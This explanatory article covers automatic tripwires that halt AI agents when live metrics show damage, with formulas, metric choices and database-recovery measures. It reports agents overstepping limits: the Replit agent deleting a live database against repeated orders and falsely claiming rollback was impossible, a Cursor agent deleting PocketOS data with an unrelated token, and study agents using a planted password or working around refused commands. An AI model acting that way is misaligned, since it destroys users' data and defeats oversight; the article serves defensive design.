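# Stopping AI agents when live measurements show damage to the systems they act on

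## What a damage-based tripwire is

A damage-based tripwire is an automatic rule that halts an AI agent when measured damage to the systems it acts on crosses a threshold. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as editing a setting, restarting a server or shipping new code. Many agents can only search records and write reports. Tripwires are for agents with write access, whose actions change systems while other people are using them.

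Companies have been cautious about giving agents write access. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. They found that 68% of the systems ran at most ten steps before a human intervened. One team's operations agent could only file bug reports for engineers to review. Other teams allowed write access but required the agent's work to pass rule-based checks in an isolated environment before it reached the live system. In these arrangements, a person or a test can catch mistakes before they cause damage. A tripwire becomes relevant when an agent acts directly on a live system, faster than anyone can review its actions.

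### Telemetry and alarms

Running systems constantly emit data about themselves, which engineers call telemetry. Google's *Monitoring*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running large services, distinguishes metrics from logs. Metrics are numbers collected at regular intervals, such as a count of requests, and logs are records of individual events. Google bases most of its alerts on metrics because they arrive in near real time, and uses the slower, more detailed logs to find the cause of a problem.

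A shop's checkout service might get 1,000 requests a second. Its error rate is the share of those requests that fail, normally 0.05%, or one failure every two seconds. Its latency is the time it takes to answer a request. Engineers usually give latency as a percentile. If the 99th percentile is 400 milliseconds, 99 of every 100 requests are answered within 400 milliseconds. An average can hide slow requests. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example of a service that typically answers in about 50 milliseconds while 5% of requests take 20 times as long. An alert on the average would miss changes in that slow group.

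A service level objective is a target for one of these measurements, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The error budget is the number of failures the target allows. The checkout gets about 2.6 billion requests in 30 days, so a 99.9% objective allows about 2.6 million failures, and the ordinary failure rate of 0.05% uses half of that budget.

An alarm is a rule that notifies someone when a metric crosses a set value. The urgency of the notification should depend on the damage. In Google's example, a low error rate that lasts more than an hour might merit a ticket, while a 100% error rate is an emergency. A tripwire is an alarm that stops the agent, whether or not it also pages an engineer.

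### From the action to the halt

Suppose an agent is tuning the checkout and acts every 10 seconds. It lowers the limit on the checkout's open database connections. Once the new setting takes effect, some customers' requests fail because no connection is free. The service counts the failures, and the monitoring system collects the counts and computes an error rate. A rule called the stop condition compares that rate with a threshold. When the rate exceeds the threshold, the rule sends a halt signal, and a mechanism outside the agent blocks its next action.

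Engineers have long run services on a similar loop. Google describes it as measuring the service, comparing the result with the objective, working out what would fix any shortfall, and then doing it. The tripwire leaves out the hard step of working out a fix. It works without an explanation of why the agent erred, because the failed requests look the same whether the agent misread a document, followed a malicious instruction or reasoned well from bad data.

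The price is that some harm has to happen first. How much depends on a simple relation:

**harm before the halt = rate of harm × (measuring delay + deciding delay + halting delay) + instant harm**

The measuring delay is the time until the damage appears in the data. The deciding delay is the time from then until the stop condition fires. Together, these make up the detection delay. The halting delay is the time from when the stop condition fires until the agent can no longer act. Instant harm is the damage an action does immediately, such as a deletion that finishes before any signal arrives. Shortening the delays does not reduce this harm.

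Say the agent's change raises the checkout's failures from 0.05% to 5%. That is 50 failures a second where there used to be half of one, so the rate of harm is 49.5 extra failures a second. If deciding and halting take no time, the age of the data settles the rest:

| Age of the data | Extra failures before the halt | Further actions by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 14,850 | 30 |
| 1 minute | 2,970 | 6 |
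| 5 seconds | about 250 | 0 |

The rule and the agent are the same in every row. A team that moves from five-minute data to five-second data cuts the harm by a factor of 60 without improving the agent.

The top row probably understates the damage, because it assumes that the 30 further actions do none of their own. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about AI systems that respond to incidents, warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that an agent can build on its first mistake and make things worse. In the worst case, where each action adds as much damage as the first, every checkout request is failing after 200 seconds, and about 204,000 requests fail over the five minutes. Stale data makes such repeated mistakes more likely. Google's guidance warns that when an action's effect takes too long to appear, an engineer may conclude that it had none, and that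 data four to five minutes old might significantly slow a response. An agent that reads the same delayed numbers can draw the same wrong conclusion and push the setting further.

Deciding and halting can be very quick by comparison. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype that checks records of agents' operations against written policies. The median time from the end of an operation was 8.4 milliseconds to a violation signal and 127 milliseconds to the enforcement action. At the checkout's rate of harm, about six requests would fail in 127 milliseconds. The prototype's decision was easier, though, because one forbidden operation is enough to break a policy, while a rise in the error rate takes a number of requests to establish. Halting can also be much slower. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent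 containment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sets the goal of isolating a misbehaving agent "within minutes" of detection by revoking its credentials. Two minutes would add 5,940 failures, far more than occurred during the delay with five-second data.

The relation includes only the harm that occurs before the agent is stopped. Stopping the agent does not restore the old setting, so the checkout keeps failing an extra 49.5 requests per second until a person or an automatic rollback does.

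### The circuit breaker

Software engineers used rules of this kind well before AI agents existed. The best-known is the circuit breaker, which Michael Nygard popularised in his book *Release It*. *Circuit Breaker* (2014) explains that when one program calls another over a network and the second stops answering, the first can tie up its own resources waiting until it fails too. To prevent this, the programmer wraps the call in an object that counts failures. In the article's sample code, the circuit opens after five consecutive failures. Every call then returns an error at once, and the failing service gets no more traffic. After a set interval, the breaker goes "half-open" and lets a single trial call through. Normal service resumes if that call succeeds; otherwise the wait starts again.

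The article also suggests tripping on a failure rate, such as 50%, or setting different limits for different faults, such as ten timeouts but three failed connections. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* applies the pattern to agents almost unchanged. It recommends an automatic cutoff for every outside service an agent depends on, with example settings of 50% errors in a 60-second window or five consecutive timeouts, and a recovery attempt every 30 seconds.

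Such a cutoff would do nothing in the checkout example, because a breaker counts only the failures of the agent's own calls. The agent's call to lower the connection limit succeeds. Customers' requests then fail, but the breaker doesn't count them. Even if it did, their 5% error rate would be far below the breaker's 50% limit. The half-open state is also a poor fit for a damage tripwire. A trial call is an easy way to find out whether a service has recovered, but letting a halted agent try one more action could repeat the damage. The tripwire does keep the breaker's basic method, which is to count failures, compare them with a limit fixed in advance, and cut the connection without waiting for a diagnosis. The stop conditions used in chaos engineering are closer to a damage tripwire. Engineers cause faults on purpose to see whether a system copes, and the stop conditions end the experiment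 once the service suffers.

### Limits, filters and monitors

Most of the safeguards that companies put around agents look at the agent or its proposed action. The crudest are caps on steps or spending. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends checking budgets before each call and halting an agent's reasoning loop at a set number of iterations or a set cost. Caps catch a kind of harm that a damage tripwire would miss. *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed job for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and overshot the budget by 860%. The overspending went unnoticed for nearly five months, according to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026). An agent can waste that much money without slowing or breaking any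 service, so a tripwire based on error rates and latency would not fire. The checkout agent, by contrast, does its damage with one cheap action, and a cap of ten steps would let it continue for another 90 seconds.

A filter checks an action before it happens. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one that allows or blocks each of an agent's interactions according to a written policy, and that answered 90% of calls in under 100 milliseconds at every load its developers tried. A filter that works prevents the harm entirely, and it is the only safeguard discussed here that can stop an irreversible action in time. But a person or a model has to recognise the bad action in advance, and that can be hard. Lowering a connection limit, for example, is routine, and whether it does damage depends on that evening's traffic. The paper also notes that a guardrail's failures are often semantic, meaning that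 the decision is wrong while the software runs normally. Agents can fail in the same way, which is a reason not to rely on service health alone. An agent that emails a customer's records to the wrong person does not change the error rate.

Other monitors read the agent's reasoning or follow its steps. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tests one such detector on 2,823 live episodes. The detector reads the text of each step, the results that tools return, and signs of trouble such as retries and errors, and takes under a millisecond per step. At the same false-alarm budget, its detection rate was 0.57 in a comparison set where failing runs had a median of eight steps left after the failure began, and 0.38 in another where they had four. This kind of monitor therefore also needs time, and it still misses many failures, but it can fire when the agent is confused and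 has not yet broken anything.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that monitors that are themselves AI models inherit the reliability limits of the agents they supervise. It names as a key challenge the design of monitors whose failures are independent of the agent's. A damage tripwire comes fairly close to this, but only if the agent cannot alter the metric. An argument that would mislead both the agent and a second model monitoring it does not change a count of failed requests. The same paper notes that rule-based monitors cover few new kinds of failure. A tripwire partly avoids this limit because its rule is about effects, so an unforeseen cause still trips it if the result shows up in the metric.

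Madhulika Srikumar, who leads the AI safety programme at the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues for monitoring agents as they run to catch failures that nobody predicted, because constraints depend on predicting the failure. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends layers of control before an action, during it and across steps, since no single control catches everything. A damage tripwire belongs late in that sequence. It is most useful where harm builds up and nobody could have judged the action wrong beforehand, and it is a poor substitute for a filter where harm is instant.

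### Amazon's outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), and its telemetry clearly showed the damage. In one incident, on 5 March, shoppers were locked out of checkout, account information and prices for six hours. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, gave figures for 2 and 5 March. On 2 March, the checkout showed wrong delivery times, with about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and the documents named Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, as part of the trigger. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the 5 March outage, which followed a production change that had skipped the formal documentation and approval process.

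How much AI contributed to these incidents is disputed. Roytburg recounts that the Financial Times saw an internal document listing "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and a later version without the phrase. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon had already had a similar dispute over a December 2025 disruption to one of its cloud services. It attributed that disruption to misconfigured access controls and responded by requiring peer review for production access.

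Amazon reportedly responded to the March outages with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, which required two reviewers for each change, more documentation and automated checks against central reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, called it "controlled friction". Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both accounts could be accurate, because the reset, as NDTV describes it, applies to changes to those systems whether or not AI helped make them.

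All of these measures work before a change goes live, so they make a bad change less likely but do little to shorten the outage when one gets through. If the losses of 5 March were spread evenly over the six hours, Amazon lost about 17,500 orders a minute, and faster detection and rollback could have reduced the total. It is hard to say how many orders a tripwire would have saved, because neither Amazon nor NDTV gives the time from the change to the first alarm. In the incident with the clearest link to AI, a person took the advice and made the change, so there was no agent to halt and a tripwire would have had to act on the deployment. A tripwire based on error rates might also have missed the problem, because a checkout can return a wrong delivery date in a response that counts as a success. Amazon evidently counted 1.6 million errors at some point, but a live error rate may not have shown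 them at the time.

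## Which actions a tripwire can protect

The first job in building a tripwire is to list what the agent could do to the systems it can reach, and to sort the list by how long each kind of harm takes to become permanent. A tripwire protects against an action only if the signal and the halt both arrive before then:

**detection delay + halting delay < time until the loss is permanent**

The checkout agent's mistake passes this test. Requests that have already failed are lost, but the next minute's requests can still be saved, and anyone with access can restore the old connection limit. Deleting the only copy of a database fails the test, because the time on the right is zero. If the hosting provider waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion, a tripwire has plenty of time to act. Somebody must also cancel the deletion, because halting the agent leaves the request in place.

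### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times in capitals not to make changes. The agent still deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*. Lemkin had not realised that the development version and the live app shared a database. The losses were real, though Lemkin called the app a demo, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*.

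The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July and wrote on 19 July that the rollback had worked. These posts appear in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's quick-start documentation already described the rollback feature.

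Neither SaaStr nor The Register reports how long the deletion took. A row count would have dropped to zero at the next reading. The error rate might not have changed, because an app that queries an empty table gets a valid, empty result.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the DataTalks.Club courses, lost his production database on 26 February 2026. He published an hour-by-hour account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that lists what it has created. Grigorev had changed computers and left the file on the old one, so Terraform began building everything again. He cancelled the run, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and copied over an archive containing the old state file.

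Grigorev didn't notice that the agent had unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then proposed running "terraform destroy" as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. That sounded logical to him, and he let it run. But the state file now listed the live course platform. At about 11 p.m., Terraform deleted the database, the network, the application servers, the load balancers and every automated snapshot.

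A simple health check would have caught the outage, which Grigorev discovered by opening the site. It would not have detected anything earlier, because the duplicates served no users. A very fast tripwire might have stopped the command partway, but only if Terraform deleted something the tripwire could detect before it deleted the database, and Grigorev does not give the order of deletion. About 24 hours after the deletion, AWS support restored the database, one table of which held 1,943,200 rows, from a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own console.

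On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted its backups.

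Railway's account agrees with Crane's on the main facts but differs on some details. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab said that narrower tokens existed but that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. He added that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. When Crane wrote his post, the data had not yet been recovered. He had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding customers' bookings from payment records. The data came back two days after the deletion, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*.

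The nine-second figure comes from Crane, and Abdelwahab gives none. The exact time matters little, because a single request did all the damage and Railway's software carried it out immediately. An alarm on failed database connections could have gone off within seconds and still been too late to prevent that damage. It might have prevented further damage, though, because agents tend to keep going after a mistake, as Abdelwahab observes.

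*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) notes that in all three cases the agent's instructions failed and the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach. Grigorev and Crane were also lucky, because neither had known that their provider held a usable copy.

### How common such accidents are

Nobody has a reliable rate for how often agents cause accidents. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates among 602 candidates, and required a supporting quotation for each record. Most of the records (285) describe weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, rather than accidents, and only five of those involved real harm. Another 92 are safety failures with no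 attacker involved, and 87 of these did real harm.

The 92 include failures of physical machines. Only 38 involve a generative AI system that took the action itself, and 34 of those did real harm. The registry does not count deletions, and Kumar and colleagues found too little reporting on reversibility to analyse it. The registry therefore contains at most 38 accidental destructive actions by such systems. Nobody knows how many agents were running, so this number cannot be converted into a risk per agent. The registry also depends on what people choose to disclose. People rarely report controls that work, so a deletion reversed from a backup in five minutes would probably never appear.

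### What decides the damage in a database

In a more controlled study, Kaya and colleagues built a synthetic shop with live and staging data, and marked every 50th live record as protected. In the first half of the study, a script with no AI involved applied 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting rows without a filter, to four relational databases (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite).

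With default settings and no backup, 68 of the 80 applicable combinations of mistake and database lost protected records permanently. With the minimum backup that each vendor documents, none did. The backup made these mistakes reversible, and recovery worked as well after ten minutes as it did immediately, so the protected records' survival no longer depended on fast detection. The test was easy because nobody made legitimate changes between the backup and the mistake. On a busy system, ten minutes of new orders would complicate the recovery.

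In the second half, agents driven by six small open-weight models worked on nine database systems in 9,468 trials. Many tasks contained a hazard that was not mentioned in the prompt. One task was to clean up staging before testers arrived the next day, and another was to free space on a disk that was 95% full. Trials lasted 26 seconds on average, with a median of 11 seconds, so metrics collected once a minute would often have arrived after the agent had finished.

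With default settings, agents permanently destroyed protected records in 15% of trials on MySQL and about the same share on SQLite. They destroyed protected records about as often on Apache Cassandra, in 62 of 432 trials, but the researchers recovered everything because Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. They added this recovery test after seeing their first results and ran it seconds after each mistake.

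ClickHouse, another of the nine, keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds (eight minutes) but doesn't protect deleted rows this way. Recovery in ClickHouse cut the number of trials with losses from 68 to 18. A tripwire has to trigger early enough for the table to be restored within those eight minutes. If its measurements are five minutes old, three minutes remain to confirm the problem, stop the agent and restore the table.

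Across all nine systems, 392 trials with default settings ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of them the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. In 154 of those 215, the prompt was to remove everything not on a list, and the backup was not on the list. Deleting a backup makes the next mistake irreversible, but a tripwire that measures error rate or latency would not detect the deletion, because customers' requests do not use the backup.

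Restricting the agent's permissions helped when the restriction covered the destructive command. On Valkey, the share of trials that lost original records fell from 11% to zero once the agent could no longer wipe a whole database. On PostgreSQL, it stayed at 4.9% because the permissions the vendor recommends for an application still let the application delete rows.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. Permanent losses occurred in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials, depending on the model. All the models were small enough to run on one laptop. The researchers tested no frontier models or commercial agents, so these percentages are a poor guide to the agents companies use. The findings about recovery should carry over better, because whether a database can undo a command does not depend on which model sent it.

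### Four classes of action

A working classification needs only four classes:

| Class | Examples | What a halt can save |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Searching logs, listing servers | Usually nothing needs saving, though a heavy query can slow a live system |
| Restorable | Changing a setting, deploying code, dropping a table that has a working backup | All harm after the halt, once someone restores the old state |
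| Restorable, but others have already seen it | Sending an email, charging a card, publishing a price | The emails or charges that have not yet gone out |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of data | Nothing, if one action does it all |

The third class exists because restoring a system does not undo the harm to people who relied on it. For example, refunding a charge does not refund the overdraft fee it caused. PocketOS eventually got its data back, but customers had already arrived on Saturday to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them.

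*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents at Amazon that makes a similar distinction. An agent may read, edit and save work locally without asking, because the system records its file edits and can reverse these actions. It may also take actions whose reach a human has limited in advance. Everything else goes to a reviewer. *L3M* acknowledges that rewinding an agent restores its files but cannot take back a web request that has already left the machine.

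An action's name is not enough to classify it. At PocketOS, the deleted volume could have been restored if the token had not also given access to the backups. In PostgreSQL, an agent that drops a table inside an open transaction can get it back by cancelling the transaction. MySQL commits the transaction before dropping the table, so cancelling doesn't restore it. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes two agents that dropped tables on production systems and did no harm, because the tables were scratch copies that the developers had just made and planned to rebuild.

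Reading can also change the class of the actions that follow. Looking up a configuration table is harmless in itself, but if the table contains a password, the agent may then be able to make every deletion that the password allows. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a table that agents with restricted permissions could read. The password appeared in the agent's results in 106 of 4,032 trials, and the agent used it in 24 of those. In most of these 24 trials, the agent made a schema change that the task had asked for but its own permissions did not allow. In two, it caused permanent losses.

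Sorting should therefore start from what Salomon and colleagues call effective authority, meaning everything the agent can cause by combining its tools, credentials and network access. For PocketOS, that would have included anything the agent could do with a domain-management token in a forgotten file. For each destructive action, the team should write down where the other copy of the data is, which credentials can delete that copy, and how long a restore takes, then test those answers. Grigorev had trusted backups that disappeared along with the original, so he now has a program that builds a fresh database from the backup every night and runs a query on it.

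### Making an instant loss slower

Several measures can move an action out of the irreversible class, or at least give a tripwire time to work.

The simplest is delayed deletion, in which the system responds to a request by marking the item and setting a later date for its removal. Abdelwahab shows a simplified version of Railway's code, which delays deletions by default. Before the PocketOS accident, Railway waited 48 hours to carry out deletions requested in its dashboard, but carried out API requests immediately. A customer who lost a volume on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the accident, learned of the difference from an employee's reply in a support thread, Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026). Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both kinds of request. ClickHouse has a similar gap, because a command can include an option that skips the 480-second wait, and the delay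 offers little protection if the agent can use that option.

The tripwire also has to be able to detect the effects of a deletion during the delay. If an app can keep using a volume for the 48 hours before it is deleted, the first error appears only when the data is permanently lost. The app should lose access immediately, while the data stays intact.

If an agent moves data instead of deleting it, a tripwire can detect the damage while it can still be undone. In one of Kaya and colleagues' trials, an agent renamed the live orders table and never changed the name back. Every row survived, but an application looking for the table would not have found it. In a real shop, requests would start to fail within seconds, and one command would fix them. However, moved data still takes up space, so moving it doesn't help when the disk is 95% full.

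Snapshots protect against a wider range of mistakes, provided the agent cannot delete them. They should be kept under separate credentials that the agent cannot read. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and has turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He notes that someone with command-line access can still turn that protection off, so it guards against accidents more than against an agent that tries to get around it. Restoring a nightly snapshot can lose almost a day of changes. Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot just before a risky action, so restoring it loses almost nothing.

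When an agent acts in small batches and pauses between them, a tripwire may be able to stop the next batch, even if the completed ones are permanent.

### Deleting a million records

Suppose an agent wrongly classes 1,000,000 customer records as inactive and has to delete them. A single statement would delete them all. The agent could instead delete 1,000 at a time, with a tripwire checking the service for 30 seconds after each batch. The 1,000 pauses would add about 8.3 hours to the full job, but if the damage showed up during the first one, the agent would have deleted only 1,000 records.

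When the signal takes longer than the pause, more batches go through:

**records lost = batch size × (1 + delay ÷ pause, rounded down)**

Here the delay is the time from the first batch to the halt. The table compares a halt during the first pause with one after five minutes.

| Batch size | Total pauses | Lost if the halt comes in the first pause | Lost if the halt takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
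| 1,000,000 | none | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 5 minutes | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 minutes | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 hours | 1,000 | 11,000 |

With five-minute data, batches of 100,000 are no better than deleting everything at once, because the job finishes as the first warning arrives.

The delay also depends on how often people use the records. Suppose the stop condition requires five failed lookups, and customers look up each record once a day on average. After the first batch, the 1,000 missing records cause one failed lookup every 86 seconds, so the first check will probably pass. Failures accumulate as more records disappear, and the fifth is likely to come during the fifth pause, when 5,000 records are gone. If customers look up each record once a month, the agent can delete about 29,000 records before the stop condition is met. If they look up each record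 once a year, it can delete about 103,000.

The order of deletion matters for the same reason. If the agent deletes the oldest accounts first, the first hundred batches may pass every check because hardly anyone uses those accounts, and the damage starts later. Deleting in random order makes the first batch a fair sample of the rest.

A routine cleanup can take 8.3 hours because it can run overnight with nobody watching, but a disk that will be full in an hour needs a faster method. One option is to double the batch size after every clean check, which finishes the job in ten batches with five minutes of pauses. The last two batches then contain about three-quarters of the records, so this only works if problems show up quickly.

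The batch limit has to be part of the database or the tool the agent calls, because the agent may find another way to delete the data. When PostgreSQL refused to let agents empty or drop a table in the free-space task, they deleted rows from the same table instead in 6 of 36 trials that Kaya and colleagues compared. The agent can also move each batch to a holding table instead of deleting it. The job still takes 8.3 hours, and a halt at any point loses no data as long as nobody empties the holding table too soon.

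### Approval before the act

A tripwire cannot protect every action. If a contract requires a single transfer, an agent cannot split a large payment into small instalments as a precaution, and nobody can take back an announcement to every customer. A person has to approve such actions before they happen.

Approval requires a mechanism that blocks an action until someone other than the agent confirms it. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not enough. Lemkin's eleven warnings did not prevent the deletion at SaaStr, and Crane's project had explicit rules against destructive commands. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete on its own, such as a code sent by text message.

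The reviewer also needs to see what an action will do. Grigorev could have stopped "terraform destroy" but let it run because the agent's explanation was plausible. A list of what the command would delete, with the live database on it, would have been much harder to approve. He now reads every plan himself and runs the commands by hand. Eisenach and colleagues' system shows the reviewer the effect of an action instead of the command.

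Approving every action takes a lot of a person's time. If an agent acts every 10 seconds and each review takes 30 seconds, one hour of the agent's work needs three hours of review. People respond by switching approvals off. Salomon and colleagues describe three developers on one team who did so because the confirmations interrupted their work, even though their machines had credentials that could reach production databases. The two table deletions mentioned earlier happened on this team. This is one anonymised case from a security company, so it doesn't show how common the habit is.

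If only one action in a hundred needs approval, the same reviewer spends less than two minutes per hour of the agent's work. Delayed deletion, protected snapshots and batching make that possible by reducing the number of actions that need approval. Approval also causes delays. An agent that reaches an irreversible step at 2 a.m. has to stop until somebody is awake, and during an outage the delay can cause further harm.

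## Choosing what to measure

A tripwire can catch an agent's mistake only if the damage shows up in a metric it watches. Most of what engineers know about choosing metrics comes from services that people and ordinary software operate. That knowledge should also apply to agents, because a bad change loses a shop the same orders whether a person or an agent made it.

### The standard signals

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* names four "golden signals" for any service with users: errors, latency, traffic and saturation.

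A request counts as an error if it fails outright, returns the wrong content with a success code, or breaks a policy, such as a promise to answer within a second. A load balancer, which shares incoming requests among servers, can count the outright failures. According to Google, only an end-to-end test, which uses the service as a customer would and checks the answer, can detect wrong content.

Latency should be measured separately for successful and failed requests, because quick failures make a service look faster. A percentile alert can also miss a slowdown that affects few requests. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate services, includes a critical alert for a 95th-percentile latency above three seconds and a warning for a 90th percentile above one second. Neither would fire if an agent's change made 4% of requests take ten seconds and left the rest fast.

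Traffic, the number of requests that arrive, drops when customers cannot reach the service. Google generally avoids monitoring systems that learn their own thresholds, but it does use simple rules that detect unexpected changes in request rates, because these rules catch severe faults very quickly. The rules can also cause false trips. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn in *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google uses agents in its operations, that a feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic can look like a failure.

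Saturation is how full a service is, measured on whichever resource will run out first. For the checkout, that might be database connections.

Many teams also use health checks, which send a server a test request. An article from USENIX, an association for computing professionals, describes checks ranging from a page that always returns a success code, which proves only that the program is running, to a resource-intensive test of the whole service. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* notes that basic checks don't test the software inside a server or its connections to other systems. The checkout would pass a basic check throughout the connection-limit mistake. A check that opened a database connection would fail about 5% of the time, as customers' requests do. With one check every 30 seconds, the first failure would come after ten minutes on average.

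Health checks can also fail on a working server. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that some load balancers had increased connection errors for more than eight hours on 20 October 2025. heise's *AWS Outage* explains that restarted servers could not report their network status, so checks on working equipment alternated between passing and failing. The system kept removing healthy capacity and adding it back, and the extra work slowed the checks further. A tripwire that relied on those checks could have halted agents that had caused no damage.

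### Completed orders and early warnings

For an online shop, completed orders come closest to measuring the harm itself, as started videos do for a video service. If an agent's change hides the "pay" button, orders fall to zero even though every request succeeds and every server is healthy. Errors are a rough substitute for lost orders. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* gives figures for Amazon's outage of 2 March 2026 that work out at about 13 errors per lost order, but the ratio could easily be different for another fault.

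Order counts are a weak measure because they vary by chance. Suppose the checkout completes 50 orders a second, or about 250 in five seconds, give or take 16. If the connection-limit mistake makes the checkout lose 5% of its orders, the count drops by about 12, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation. But failed requests rise from two or three to 250 over the same five seconds.

Machine metrics can reveal a problem before it causes measurable harm. Suppose an agent lowers the connection limit from 200 to 100 at 3 p.m., while the checkout is using 90 connections. No request fails, but usage jumps from 45% to 90% of the limit. At 7 p.m. the evening rush needs 120 connections, and customers start to see errors. A saturation metric would have shown the danger four hours earlier. If the agent acts every 10 seconds, it takes 1,440 more actions in those four hours, which makes it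 much harder to tell which action caused the errors.

However, 90% usage may be what the team wanted if the agent's job was to cut spare capacity. Google advises engineers to spend much more effort on catching symptoms that users feel than on catching internal causes, and to act on causes only when they are very definite and imminent. A stop condition therefore usually needs both user-facing symptoms and machine metrics, but a machine metric should meet a stricter standard before it halts the agent on its own.

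### How an error rate misleads

An error rate is the number of failed requests divided by the total number received, so an agent can lower it by cutting off customers whose requests fail more often than average. Suppose half of the checkout's customers connect through a region where 0.08% of requests fail, and the other half through a region where 0.02% fail. The overall rate is the usual 0.05%. If the agent then changes a routing setting and cuts off the first region, the checkout receives 500 requests a second instead of 1,000, and its error rate falls to 0.02%. Latency and saturation probably improve too, because the servers have less to do. Traffic is the only one of the four golden signals that shows the loss of half the customers.

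Customers' reactions distort the rate as well. In the next example, the affected half can still reach the checkout, but all their requests fail.

| What the affected customers do | Failed requests per second | Successful requests per second | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Mostly give up, and send a tenth as many requests | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| Use an app that retries each failure three times | 2,000 | 500 | 80% |

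The shop loses the same customers in all three rows.

In *Meaningful Availability*, Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) found both distortions in Google's office applications, along with a third. In one large group of users, the most active 1% made 62% of all requests. A fault that blocked only those users would produce a 62% error rate, compared with 38% for a fault that blocked everyone else. In another case, Gmail appeared to be failing badly for a customer with more than 100,000 users because a third-party app kept retrying a failed mailbox sync for a handful of people.

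To remedy this, Hauer and colleagues measure how long the service works for each user. They count the time between two requests from the same user as uptime if the earlier request succeeded and as downtime if it failed. For Gmail, gaps of more than 30 minutes count as inactivity instead. This gives every user's time equal weight, and retries barely affect the result. Pinterest had similar trouble with success rates and adopted the same kind of metric, as Mukherji (2021) describes in *User Uptime in Practice*.

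This metric would still miss the customers the routing change cut off. Their requests never reach the server's log, so the metric counts them as up if they get through again within 30 minutes and as inactive otherwise. Google also took about a year to deploy the metric across its office applications. A tripwire can deal with most of the problem with less work by checking the numbers of successful requests and completed orders alongside the error rate. Those numbers rise and fall with the time of day, so the stop condition has to compare them with normal levels for that hour.

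### From the agent's reach to a list of signals

The checkout's own metrics are not enough if the agent can break something else. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) injected five kinds of fault into a test social network and had a language model generate repairs and carry them out immediately. On average, 25.6% of the services that the original fault had not affected got worse after the repair. For a memory leak the figure was 35%, because the model's restart disrupted three other services.

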